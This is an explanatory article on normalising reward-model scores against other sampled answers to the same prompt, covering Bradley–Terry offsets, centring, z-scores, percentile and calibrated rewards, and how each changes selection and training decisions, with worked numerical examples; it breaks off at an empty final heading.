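# Normalising reward-model scores against sampled answers to the same prompt

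## What does it mean to normalise a reward score against other answers to the same prompt?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to track how good the answer is. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model learns to write answers that people prefer. People cannot judge every answer that comes up in training, so developers fit a reward model to a limited set of human judgements and use its scores in place of further judgements. They also use the scores outside training, for instance to pick the best of several answers to one question or to decide which answers in a large dataset to keep.

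A reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). Developers usually build the reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). That number has no unit and no maximum, so a score of 3.5 is hard to interpret on its own. It may be high for one prompt and low for another.

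One remedy is to compare the score of the answer being judged, the candidate answer, with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A language model writes m of these other answers, called reference answers, and the reward model scores them too. The normalised score measures where the candidate's reward score falls relative to the reference answers' scores.

The reference policy is the language model that writes the references, together with its sampling settings. The settings are included because the same model writes different answers at a different temperature (the setting that controls how random its choices are), and different references give the candidate a different normalised score. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward models select data, used twelve references per prompt on its main dataset, six from each of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B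 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at temperature 0.7. Someone who repeats the procedure with another model computes a different quantity, even if the reward model is the same.

### Why the scores have no common zero

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and training adjusts the reward model to score that answer higher. The standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each competitor i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If the competitors are answers and pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), where rᵢ is answer i's reward score, this probability is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

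For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the gap is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 give exactly the same loss. More generally, add any amount c(x) to every score on prompt x:

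[ r(x, y⁺) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) + c(x) ] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

An amount added to the reward of every answer to a prompt cancels when two of those answers are compared, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states as a proposition that the shifted and unshifted rewards imply the same preference probabilities. So two reward models that differ only in the prompt offset, c(x), fit the training data equally well, and no number of additional same-prompt comparisons will tell them apart.

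The sporting analogy helps here. Each prompt is like a league whose teams only ever play one another. The results rank the teams inside each league, and they leave open whether the champion of one league would beat the bottom team of the next. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe reward modelling in much this way, as one Bradley–Terry model per prompt with all of them merged into a single network. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, draw the consequence for averages. The mean score that a language model's answers would earn on a prompt depends on the arbitrary offset, so the Bradley–Terry model does not identify it. (Because a single network produces all the scores, the offsets it ends up with need not be haphazard, and the same paper found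 prompt averages fairly predictable in practice.)

Multiplying the scores on a prompt by a factor a(x), the prompt scale, does change the loss. For example, doubling the gap between two scores from 1 to 2 raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. But the loss ties the gap to how reliably annotators prefer one answer to the other. They may agree almost unanimously about a small slip in a factual answer but split over a large difference between two poems. A wide spread of scores on a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the answers differ widely in quality.

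The missing zero results from both the Bradley–Terry formula and the way the data is paired. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the theory doesn't require both answers in a comparison to belong to the same prompt, although that is the common practice. When an annotator compares an answer to prompt x₁ with an answer to prompt x₂, the difference in scores includes c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the prompt offsets no longer cancel. With enough of these comparisons, the scores are determined up to one constant shared by every prompt, which is harmless because it doesn't affect any comparison between answers.

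### What absolute ratings change

Other reward models learn from ratings. Annotators give each answer a mark, say from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and training minimises the squared difference between score and mark. Here an offset does cost something. Take n answers to one prompt, with eⱼ the score of answer j minus its rating and ē the average of these errors. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the loss into two parts:

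(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē²

The first part measures errors in how far apart the model scores the answers to this prompt. The second is the square of ē, the difference between the prompt's average score and its average rating. Adding c to every score doesn't change the first part but turns the second into (ē + c)². For example, if a reward model scores two answers 3 and 1, matching their ratings, its regression loss is zero. Adding 5 to both scores raises the regression loss to 25 but leaves the Bradley–Terry loss at 0.13.

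A reward model that learns from ratings takes its zero point from the rating scale. How useful that zero point is depends on how well the model fits the ratings and on whether annotators mean the same thing by a 3 on a poem and a 3 on a proof. Users have to find out how a reward model was trained before assuming anything about its offsets. Of the six main reward models in the *Poolwise* study, three learned from pairwise preferences and three from ratings, and some of the study's larger models combine the two losses.

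Hong and colleagues keep the pairwise loss and add a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch. They introduced it to restrain extreme scores, which they link to reward models that fit their training data but do poorly on unfamiliar prompts and answers. The penalty also discourages the scores as a whole from drifting up or down. But it pulls the average for the whole batch toward zero, not the average for each prompt. Two prompts with average scores of −3 and +3 cancel out, so the penalty does not reduce the difference between them.

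### Three formulas

Normalising against reference answers works on scores that already exist, whatever loss produced them. Let r₁, …, rₘ be the scores of the m reference answers to prompt x, with mean and standard deviation

μ(x) = (1/m) Σ rᵢ  and  s(x) = √[ (1/m) Σ (rᵢ − μ(x))² ]

Baseline subtraction, or centring, takes the mean away from the candidate's score:

centred score = r(x, y) − μ(x)

The normalised score keeps the reward model's units, but a score of zero now means that an answer is as good as the average reference answer, according to this reward model. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) applies this approach to language-model training. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model to be trained writes k answers to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the stored scores supply a penalty term in the reward during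 training.

The z-score goes one step further and divides by the spread:

z-score = ( r(x, y) − μ(x) ) / s(x)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the candidate's score is above or below the average reference score. When all the references have the same score, s(x) is zero and the z-score is undefined. The formula for s(x) above divides by m, which gives the population standard deviation. Some software divides by m − 1 instead, which makes every z-score about 13 per cent smaller when there are four references.

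The percentile score drops distances altogether and counts:

percentile score = (number of references with rᵢ ≤ r(x, y)) / m

The percentile runs from 0 to 1, and ties count in the candidate's favour. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) build a training method on it in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. They first define the percentile as the probability that a fresh answer from the reference policy scores no higher than the candidate, then estimate it by counting over a sample of between 1 and 20 references. The other two formulas also rely on estimates, because μ(x) and s(x) computed from a finite set of references only approximate the true mean and spread, which the reward model and the reference policy together determine.

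Matrenok and colleagues chose the percentile because, if scores vary continuously, the percentile scores of the reference policy's own answers spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, however the raw scores are distributed. This let them calculate exactly a constant in their training objective that is otherwise very hard to estimate.

The results of all three formulas depend on whether the candidate counts among its own references. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski exclude it by sampling the references separately. Including it moves the mean towards the candidate's score, which multiplies the centred score by m / (m + 1). With four other references, a centred score of 1.0 becomes 0.8.

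Global normalisation, by contrast, computes one mean and one standard deviation over answers to many prompts and applies them to every score. The resulting scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so they look much like z-scores. But because every score is shifted and rescaled in the same way, the ranking of answers across all prompts stays the same and the prompt offsets remain.

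### Two prompts, worked through

Suppose the reference answers to prompt A score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those to prompt B score 5, 7, 9 and 11. The candidate on A scores 3.5 and the candidate on B scores 10.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scores | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 7, 9, 11 |
| Reference mean μ(x) | 2.5 | 8 |
| Reference standard deviation s(x) | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Candidate, raw score | 3.5 | 10 |
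| Candidate, centred score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Candidate, z-score | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Candidate, percentile score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Candidate, global normalisation over all eight references | −0.54 | 1.45 |

B's candidate is far ahead of A's on raw scores, with a lead of 6.5. Centring cuts the lead to 1.0, and the z-score and the percentile erase it. Global normalisation changes the units but keeps the raw ranking, with B's candidate well above the overall average and A's below it.

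The ties occur because every number on prompt B is twice the matching number on prompt A, plus 3. Relative to A, B has an offset of 3 and a scale of 2. The z-score cancels both exactly, and neither affects the percentile because neither changes the order of the answers. If B's candidate broke this pattern by scoring 10.9 instead of 10, its z-score would rise to 1.30, but its percentile would stay at 0.75 because it would still beat only three of the four references.

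The table does not show whether the tie is right. The 3 and the 2 may be quirks of how the reward model handles prompt B, in which case the two candidates are equally good and the raw scores were misleading. Or the reference policy may be better at B, in which case its answers deserve their higher scores and normalising has removed a real difference. The eight reference scores would be the same in both cases. A percentile of 0.75 means that the candidate scored at least as high as three of four other answers. It does not mean a 75 per cent chance of being correct, because all five answers could be wrong.

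### An early use in image generation

The practice has a precedent outside language models. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to raise rewards such as a predicted aesthetic rating or a small file size after compression. They note that practitioners usually normalise rewards to zero mean and unit variance. They did this separately for each prompt, using a running mean and standard deviation of that prompt's rewards.

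The file-size tasks used 398 animals as prompts, but each round of training produced only 256 images, so many prompts received no image in any one round. A running record, carried over from earlier rounds, was needed to give each new image something to be compared with. The reference policy was the image generator itself, which kept changing during training. One rival method in the experiments used a percentile in a similar role, discarding images that fell below a cut-off computed separately for each prompt.

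In training of that kind, it may be enough to know that one image beat the usual result for its prompt. But comparing an answer with others doesn't establish whether it is correct or merely plausible. The raw score may contain that information, mixed with the prompt's offset and scale. The relative score is free of the offset, but it depends on which answers the reference policy happened to write.

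## Which differences between prompts does each method remove?

To see what each formula removes, suppose that every answer y to prompt x has a quality q(x, y), on a scale that means the same thing for every prompt. The reward model's score is a shifted and stretched copy of that quality:

r(x, y) = c(x) + a(x) · q(x, y),  with a(x) > 0

The shift c(x) is the prompt offset and the stretch a(x) is the prompt scale. Because a(x) is positive, a better answer always scores higher than a worse answer to the same prompt. Real reward models break that rule whenever they score a plausible wrong answer above a correct one. Normalisation can't correct this, because centring and z-scores never change the order of two answers to a prompt, and the percentile can at most turn a difference into a tie. Normalisation might fix comparisons between answers to different prompts.

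One way to look for offsets is to hold the answer fixed and change only the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute. For each prompt, a language model wrote 16 answers, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. The analysis kept only answers that could be used unchanged with both versions. The same answer tended to score higher under the white and male prompts, so the difference had to come from the prompt.

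The size of the shift also depended on the answer. Swapping the racial attribute moved the score by 0.331 for answers written for the white prompts and by 0.153 for answers written for the black prompts. A pure offset would have moved both groups by the same amount, so the formula above is a simplification. Subtracting one number per prompt can remove only the part of the shift that all answers to the prompt share.

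### What cancels, and at what price

Let q̄(x) be the mean quality of the reference answers and s_q(x) the standard deviation of their quality. Every reference score contains the same c(x), so their mean contains it too. Their spread doesn't, because adding a constant to a set of numbers leaves the distances between them alone:

μ(x) = c(x) + a(x) · q̄(x)
s(x) = a(x) · s_q(x)

Centring subtracts the first of these from the candidate's score:

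r(x, y) − μ(x) = a(x) · [ q(x, y) − q̄(x) ]

Centring removes the prompt's offset but keeps its scale, a(x). A candidate that is one unit of quality better than the average reference therefore gets a centred score of 1 on a prompt with a(x) = 1 and a score of 3 on a prompt with a(x) = 3. Centring also removes information about how good the reference answers are, because the average reference answer scores zero whether it is excellent or useless.

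Statisticians routinely do something similar when they fit Bradley–Terry models. The model doesn't fix a zero point, so *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all the items to sum to zero. This convention is harmless for a single set of items, but applying it to each prompt separately affects comparisons across prompts, because it gives every prompt's reference answers the same average score.

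The z-score divides by s(x), and the prompt scale cancels as well:

[ r(x, y) − μ(x) ] / s(x) = [ q(x, y) − q̄(x) ] / s_q(x)

The z-score also removes real differences between prompts in how much the quality of answers varies. If the references on one prompt are nearly equally good, with s_q = 0.1, a candidate that beats their average by a trivial 0.1 gets a z-score of 1. On a prompt with s_q = 3, a candidate has to beat the average by 3 to get the same z-score.

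Z-scores of this kind are standard in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method in which the model being trained writes a group of answers to each prompt and the algorithm normalises each answer's reward against the group. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked the cancellation numerically by applying four combinations of shift and positive stretch to the rewards of fixed groups of answers. The coefficients that determine the training update showed no systematic change. The paper warns that distortions which affect answers differently can change the normalised rewards, and the demographic experiment found shifts of that kind.

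*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) includes in its comparisons a scheme that subtracts each prompt's own mean but divides by one standard deviation computed over the whole training batch. This removes differences in offset between prompts but not differences in scale, because every prompt has the same divisor. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation also gives prompts different weights in the training update, and that these weights depend on which answers the model happened to sample.

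The percentile cancels the most. A reference scores no higher than the candidate exactly when its quality is no higher:

c(x) + a(x) · qᵢ ≤ c(x) + a(x) · q  if and only if  qᵢ ≤ q

If the score is r(x, y) = gₓ(q(x, y)), where q is quality and gₓ is any strictly increasing function, which may differ between prompts, the percentile does not depend on gₓ. The z-score does not have this property. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* notes that centring and standardising remove only affine changes, meaning a shift combined with a stretch.

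For example, take references with qualities 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a candidate with quality 3.5. If the scores equal the qualities, the z-score is 0.89 and the percentile 0.75. Suppose that on another prompt the reward model's score doubles with each extra unit of quality, so the references score 2, 4, 8 and 16 and the candidate 11.3. The answers are just as good as before, but the z-score drops to 0.71, while the percentile stays at 0.75.

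The percentile loses the size of the differences between scores. Against references that score 1, 2, 3 and 4, candidates that score 4.1 and 40 both get a percentile of 1. Even if the reward model scores a correct answer far above a near miss, the two answers get the same percentile when no reference score falls between them.

| Method | What remains, in terms of quality | Distortion it cancels | What it loses |
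|---|---|---|---|
| Centred score | a(x) · [ q − q̄(x) ] | Offset | The references' mean quality |
| Z-score | [ q − q̄(x) ] / s_q(x) | Offset and scale | The references' mean quality and its spread |
| Percentile score | Share of references with qᵢ ≤ q | Any strictly increasing distortion | Everything except the candidate's rank among the references |

### Why the offset can't be removed on its own

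The main limit of all these methods follows from the formula for the reference mean, μ(x) = c(x) + a(x) · q̄(x). Subtracting the mean removes both the unwanted offset, c(x), and the term a(x) · q̄(x), which measures how well the reference policy did on the prompt and may be what the user needs.

A centred score alone does not determine whether an answer is correct. Suppose the references to a prompt have a mean score of 6 and the prompt scale is 1. The offset might be 5 and the references' mean quality 1, or the offset might be 1 and their mean quality 5. A candidate that scores 7 has a centred score of 1 in both cases, but its quality is 2 in the first and 6 in the second. If an answer needs a quality of at least 4 to be correct, the candidate is wrong in the first case and right in the second.

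Looking more closely at the reference scores doesn't help. Choose any number b(x) for each prompt, raise the offset from c(x) to c(x) + a(x)·b(x), and lower the quality of every answer to that prompt by b(x). The score of every possible answer stays exactly as it was:

[ c(x) + a(x) · b(x) ] + a(x) · [ q(x, y) − b(x) ] = c(x) + a(x) · q(x, y)

Two very different accounts of the prompt therefore imply the same mean, spread and ranking. Sampling a thousand references instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of μ(x), but μ(x) is still the sum of two unknown parts.

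Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also conclude that no pool of references isolates a pure prompt component. If the reference mean measured only the offset, which depends on the reward model and the prompt, it wouldn't matter which language model wrote the references. They compared their usual mixture of twelve references with six references from a single model, using the centred scores to select the top 30 per cent of answers. With the six Qwen references, the average human rating of the selected answers was lower by 0.026 to 0.092 points on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model. With the six Llama references, the change ranged from −0.035 to +0.044. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the confidence intervals excluded zero for only two of the Qwen comparisons, and using half as many references also adds noise.

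A clearer sign is that, after centring with the mixed references, between 29 and 102 fewer of the 454 selected answers came from the third of prompts whose candidates had the best human ratings. Removing an offset unrelated to quality gives no reason to expect this drop, but removing the references' mean quality does if prompts with good candidates also tend to have good references.

Centring removes the offset cleanly if the references have the same mean quality k on every prompt. The centred score is then a(x) · [ q(x, y) − k ], which loses only a constant shared by all prompts. If the mean quality varies but the user knows it, they can add a(x) · q̄(x) to the centred score to recover a(x) · q(x, y). This requires knowing the scale a(x) or assuming it is the same for every prompt. In the simplest case, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then q̄(x) is the share of references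 that are correct, which the user can measure with a verifier, such as unit tests, that labels each answer correct or wrong.

The other two methods require more of the reference answers. Z-scores are comparable in absolute terms only if the references have the same mean and spread of quality on every prompt. Percentiles require the whole distribution of reference quality to be the same on every prompt. A method that cancels more kinds of distortion therefore depends on stronger assumptions about the references.

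### Centring on one answer: the log-sigmoid

Some methods combine subtraction with a curve. The best-developed example comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, in which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ask what a language model should be trained to maximise when only a Bradley–Terry reward model is available. They define a good answer as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference answer y_ref to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that y is good is then σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ), where σ is the logistic function (or sigmoid) from the previous section.

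The second ingredient is the usual training objective. Training looks for a model with a high average utility u(x, y), minus a penalty γ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀. The best solution to this problem has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( u(x, y) / γ )

Wang and colleagues want the trained model to favour answers in proportion to their chance of being good, with γ controlling how strongly:

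π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(y is good)^(1/γ)

The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of the probability that y is good. That gives their theorem. Suppose that "good" means preferred to the reference answer, that the Bradley–Terry model holds, and that training maximises utility with the KL penalty. Then the utility that achieves the goal is

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

Under the offset-and-scale formula, the quantity inside the sigmoid is a(x) · [ q(x, y) − q(x, y_ref) ], so the offset cancels but the scale remains. The theorem needs that scale to be right, because under the Bradley–Terry assumption a score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, on every prompt. If a(x) stretches the scores for reasons other than strength of preference, the sigmoid returns a wrong probability. Dividing by the references' standard deviation first wouldn't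 solve this, since a gap measured in standard deviations is not a log-odds of preference either.

The subtraction has to come before the curve. Two answers with scores of 0 and 1 have log-sigmoids of −0.69 and −0.31, a gap of 0.38. If an arbitrary offset adds 5 to both scores, the gap shrinks to 0.004, and training would barely favour the better answer. Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear curve applied to uncentred Bradley–Terry scores has this problem. Subtraction without the curve does not change the solution of the training problem, because it multiplies the exponential term for every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

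The log-sigmoid adds diminishing returns. It is nearly a straight line well below the reference and flattens out towards zero well above it. Wang and colleagues consider one answer with a 99 per cent chance of beating the reference and another with a 99.9 per cent chance. With raw rewards and γ = 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, people would hardly notice the difference between the two, and it seems unlikely that a reward model can measure it reliably.

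The choice of reference decides whether the scores mean the same thing across prompts. When training for harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". A refusal is about equally harmless whatever the question, so this comes close to the clean case in which the reference has the same quality everywhere. A refusal is a poor standard of helpfulness, though. There they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and aimed for the score that 85 per cent of its answers fall below. They estimated this value by assuming that scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution, which puts the 85 per cent point about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean:

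r_ref(x) ≈ μ(x) + 1.04 · s(x) = c(x) + a(x) · [ q̄(x) + 1.04 · s_q(x) ]

The reference policy's own performance is back in the formula. "Good" now means good by the standards of the starting model on that prompt.

Reward models that learn from labels on single answers can work without the reference. If annotators mark each answer as good or not good and the model learns the log-odds of "good", a score of zero means even odds that the answer is good, on every prompt. Wang and colleagues show that the right utility in this case is log σ(r(x, y)).

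### Averaging over several references

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid without the logarithm and average it over M references:

(1/M) Σ σ( r(x, y) − rᵢ )

Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the candidate beats one reference, so the average is the probability that it beats a reference picked at random from the set.

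The percentile has the same structure, except that each comparison counts as a full win or a full loss. With a sigmoid, a narrow win counts for little more than 0.5 and a clear win for nearly 1. In the previous section's example, prompt A has references scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a candidate scoring 3.5, and prompt B has the same pattern with twice the spread. The average sigmoid is 0.69 on prompt A and 0.74 on prompt B, while the percentile is 0.75 on both.

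The prompt scale explains the difference. As the scale grows, every sigmoid moves towards 0 or 1 and the average approaches the percentile. When all the differences are small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, and the average becomes

1/2 + [ r(x, y) − μ(x) ] / 4

which is the centred score in different units. So the average sigmoid behaves like centring on prompts where the scores are close together and like the percentile on prompts where they are far apart. That is sensible if the spread reflects how sure the reward model should be. If the spread is an accident of the prompt, the same formula is in effect applying different methods to different prompts.

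### The calibrated reward

With a very large number of references, the percentile settles down to a fixed value for each answer. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call this value the calibrated reward and define it as the probability that the candidate outscores a fresh answer z from the reference policy, with ties counted as half:

C(x, y) = P( r(x, z) < r(x, y) ) + ½ · P( r(x, z) = r(x, y) )

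Apart from how it treats ties, the calibrated reward is the cumulative distribution function of the reference policy's scores on the prompt. Its average over another model's answers equals that model's win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model. Despite its name, the calibrated reward is not the probability that an answer is correct, and neither is the percentile.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that the calibrated reward never reverses the order of two answers and that it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the reward model. They see the second property as a form of robustness, because the reward model then only has to rank the answers to each prompt correctly.

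They also scored 100 reference-policy answers to each of ten random prompts from a helpfulness dataset and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were far from the straight line they would follow if score and rank agreed, and the distance varied between prompts. The percentile can remove differences in the shape of these curves, which a z-score can't. But the plots don't show what causes the shapes. The reward model might compress high scores on some prompts and not others, or the reference policy might write answers of nearly equal quality on one prompt and of widely varying quality on another.

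The reference policy's own answers have evenly spread percentiles, and Matrenok and colleagues built their training method on this property. For example, suppose five answers are drawn from the reference policy, with one as the candidate and the other four as references. If no two scores are equal, the candidate is equally likely to have any of the five ranks, because all five answers came from the same policy. Its percentile is therefore 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, each with probability one fifth.

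Matrenok and colleagues include the general proof as a well-known result. For any α between 0 and 1, an answer's percentile is at most α exactly when its score is at or below the α-quantile of the reference policy's scores, which by definition happens with probability α. The proof assumes that scores vary continuously. Balashankar and colleagues make a similar assumption and argue that it is a reasonable approximation when each answer is very unlikely, as most long answers are.

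Because the percentiles are spread evenly, they have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29 on every prompt. Taking their z-scores would subtract the same number and divide by the same number on every prompt, so it would not change how prompts compare. A reference policy that always answers correctly also has the same distribution of percentiles as one that always answers wrongly, so the distribution contains no information about the policy's overall quality.

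If a user wants distances back, the percentiles can be transformed again. Matrenok and colleagues show that applying the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function turns their even spread into a bell curve with any chosen mean and width. The result looks like an ordinary z-score, and it carries the same information if the original scores were normally distributed. Otherwise, the new distances come from the bell curve, and the reward model's own distances are still lost.

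### What ties change

Tied scores make the spread uneven. Ties always occur when the reference policy produces the same answer twice, because a deterministic reward model gives identical answers the same score. They are also common when the reward can take only a few values.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails, and the reference policy passes 30 per cent of the time. The percentile formula from the previous section counts a tie as a full win. A failing program ties with the 70 per cent of references that also fail, so its percentile is 0.70, while a passing program's is 1. If a tie counts as half a win, the failing program gets 0.35 and the passing one gets 0.85.

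Counting ties as half keeps the reference policy's average at 0.5 on every prompt. If ties count in full, the average is 0.79 in this example, and would be 0.75 at a pass rate of 50 per cent and 0.91 at 10 or 90 per cent. Half-counting also widens the gap between passing and failing programs here from 0.3 to 0.5.

Matrenok and colleagues treat a finely graded reward, such as the share of unit tests passed, as continuous. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, they estimate the probability of each value from the sampled answers instead of assuming an even spread.

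Language models that judge answers with whole-number ratings also produce many ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to rate each answer ten times. Even after the ratings were averaged, 27 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied for one model and 36 per cent for the other.

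## Which decisions can normalisation change?

Normalising scores is useful only if it changes what the user does with them. Whether it can change a decision depends mainly on whether that decision compares answers to the same prompt or to different prompts.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Take two candidate answers, y and y′, to the same prompt, and normalise both against one fixed set of references. Their z-scores differ by

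[ r(x, y) − μ(x) ] / s(x) − [ r(x, y′) − μ(x) ] / s(x) = [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] / s(x)

Normalisation does not change the order of answers to the same prompt. The z-score subtracts the same reference mean from every raw score and divides by the same positive s(x), while centring only subtracts the mean. Anything that depends only on this order therefore stays the same, including the winner of best-of-n selection, in which a user samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Pair accuracy, the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, is also unchanged. The same is true of the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) within a prompt, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

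Suppose a fluent but wrong answer to a maths problem scores 6 and a terse, correct one scores 5, while the references have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The wrong answer still ranks higher after normalisation, with a centred score of 2 against 1 and a z-score of 1 against 0.5.

Reward models make this kind of mistake fairly often. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, sampled 512 answers per problem and computed an AUROC for each problem with at least one correct answer. On 83 programming problems, the reward model's average AUROC was 0.865, and it beat chance on 96 per cent of them. On 27 competition maths problems, a different reward model averaged 0.597 and beat chance on only 70 per cent, though the 70 per cent figure is rough because the sample is small. Centring or z-scoring each problem's scores would leave all 110 AUROCs unchanged.

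Other tests also show large differences between reward models and tasks. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a reward model had an average AUROC of 0.79 within groups that contained both correct and wrong answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) paired correct and wrong answers that the same language model had written to the same prompt. The best reward model they tested scored the correct answer higher in 69 per cent of pairs, averaged over five benchmarks. On programming problems, two of the reward models did worse than chance.

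The percentile can't reverse the order either, but it ties any two candidates that have no reference score between them. Suppose the n candidates and the references come from the same policy and no two raw scores are equal. A single reference is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps around the candidates' scores, and only one gap separates the two best candidates. So the two best tie with probability n / (n + 1). With m references, the probability is n / (n + m). For best-of-16 selection, that is 80 per cent with four references, and it is still 25 per cent with 48.

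Breaking these ties at random will sometimes discard the answer with the highest raw score. AUROC counts a tie as half a correctly ordered pair, so a tie increases it if the wrong answer used to score higher and reduces it if the correct answer did. Breaking ties by raw score restores the original order.

All this assumes that the candidates share one reference set. If the user draws new references for each candidate, chance differences between the sets can reverse the order. An answer that scores 5 against references averaging 4.5 has a centred score of 0.5, while one that scores 4.8 against references averaging 4 has a centred score of 0.8. Using the other candidates as references preserves the order, even though each candidate then has a slightly different set. With n candidates, the centred score is then the candidate's score minus the group mean, all multiplied by n / (n − 1), and the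 z-score also rises with that difference.

### Decisions that combine prompts or reward models

Normalisation has more influence once a decision combines several prompts or several reward models:

| Decision | Centred score | Z-score | Percentile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n, pair accuracy, AUROC within a prompt | No change | No change | Adds ties |
| One acceptance threshold for all prompts | Can change | Can change | Can change |
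| Selection from a pool of many prompts | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Which of two models has the higher average on the same prompts | No change | Can change | Can change |
| Best answer by a sum of separately normalised reward models | No change | Can change | Can change |
| Best policy under a KL penalty | No change | Each prompt has its own penalty | Different target |

Suppose a user accepts every answer whose normalised score is at least τ. With centred scores, this rule accepts an answer if r(x, y) ≥ μ(x) + τ, and with z-scores, if r(x, y) ≥ μ(x) + τ · s(x). A fixed threshold on the normalised scores is therefore a threshold on the raw scores that varies by prompt. With many references, a percentile threshold of 0.75 accepts about a quarter of the reference policy's answers to each prompt, regardless of how many of the policy's answers are correct.

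A threshold on raw scores may not work well either. *SWE-RM* (2025) compares two reward models for software-engineering agents and reports AUROCs that differ by 0.095. One model consistently scored successful attempts high and failed attempts low, which makes a reliable threshold possible. The other model's scores for successful and failed attempts overlapped. Best-of-n tests can miss this difference because their results depend only on which attempt ranks first.

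Filtering a dataset is similar. Suppose the candidates on prompt A score 3.5, 2 and 1, those on prompt B score 10, 9 and 6, and the user wants to keep three of the six. By raw score, all three come from B. The reference sets from the earlier worked example have means of 2.5 and 8, so the centred scores are 1, −0.5 and −1.5 on A and 2, 1 and −2 on B. The user now keeps two answers from B and one from A. Normalisation has changed how many answers are kept for each prompt, but not how the answers to the same prompt rank against each other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that changing the number kept per prompt in this way lowered the average human rating of the selected answers for all six of their main reward models.

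Developers also average reward scores over prompts to compare language models. If both models answer the same prompts, centring shifts both averages by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Z-scores can change the winner. Suppose model P beats model Q by 4 points on a prompt where the reference scores have a standard deviation of 4, and loses by 2 points on a prompt where the standard deviation is 1. P leads by 1 point on the raw average. In z-scores, P wins the first prompt by 1 and loses the second by 2, so Q leads by 0.5 on average. If the models answered different prompts, centring could change the winner too.

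Normalisation can reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt only when scores from several reward models are added together. Suppose one reward model measures helpfulness and another harmlessness. Answer P scores 6 and 1, and answer Q scores 2 and 3, so P has the higher raw total, 7 to 5. If the reference standard deviations are 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, dividing by them gives P a total of 2.5 and Q a total of 3.5. Subtracting the means as well would shift both totals equally. Each reward model still ranks the answers as before, but harmlessness now counts for more. A correct answer can therefore overtake a plausible wrong one, but only if at least one of the reward models already scored it higher. Normalising the total instead of the separate scores preserves the order.

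### What changes in training

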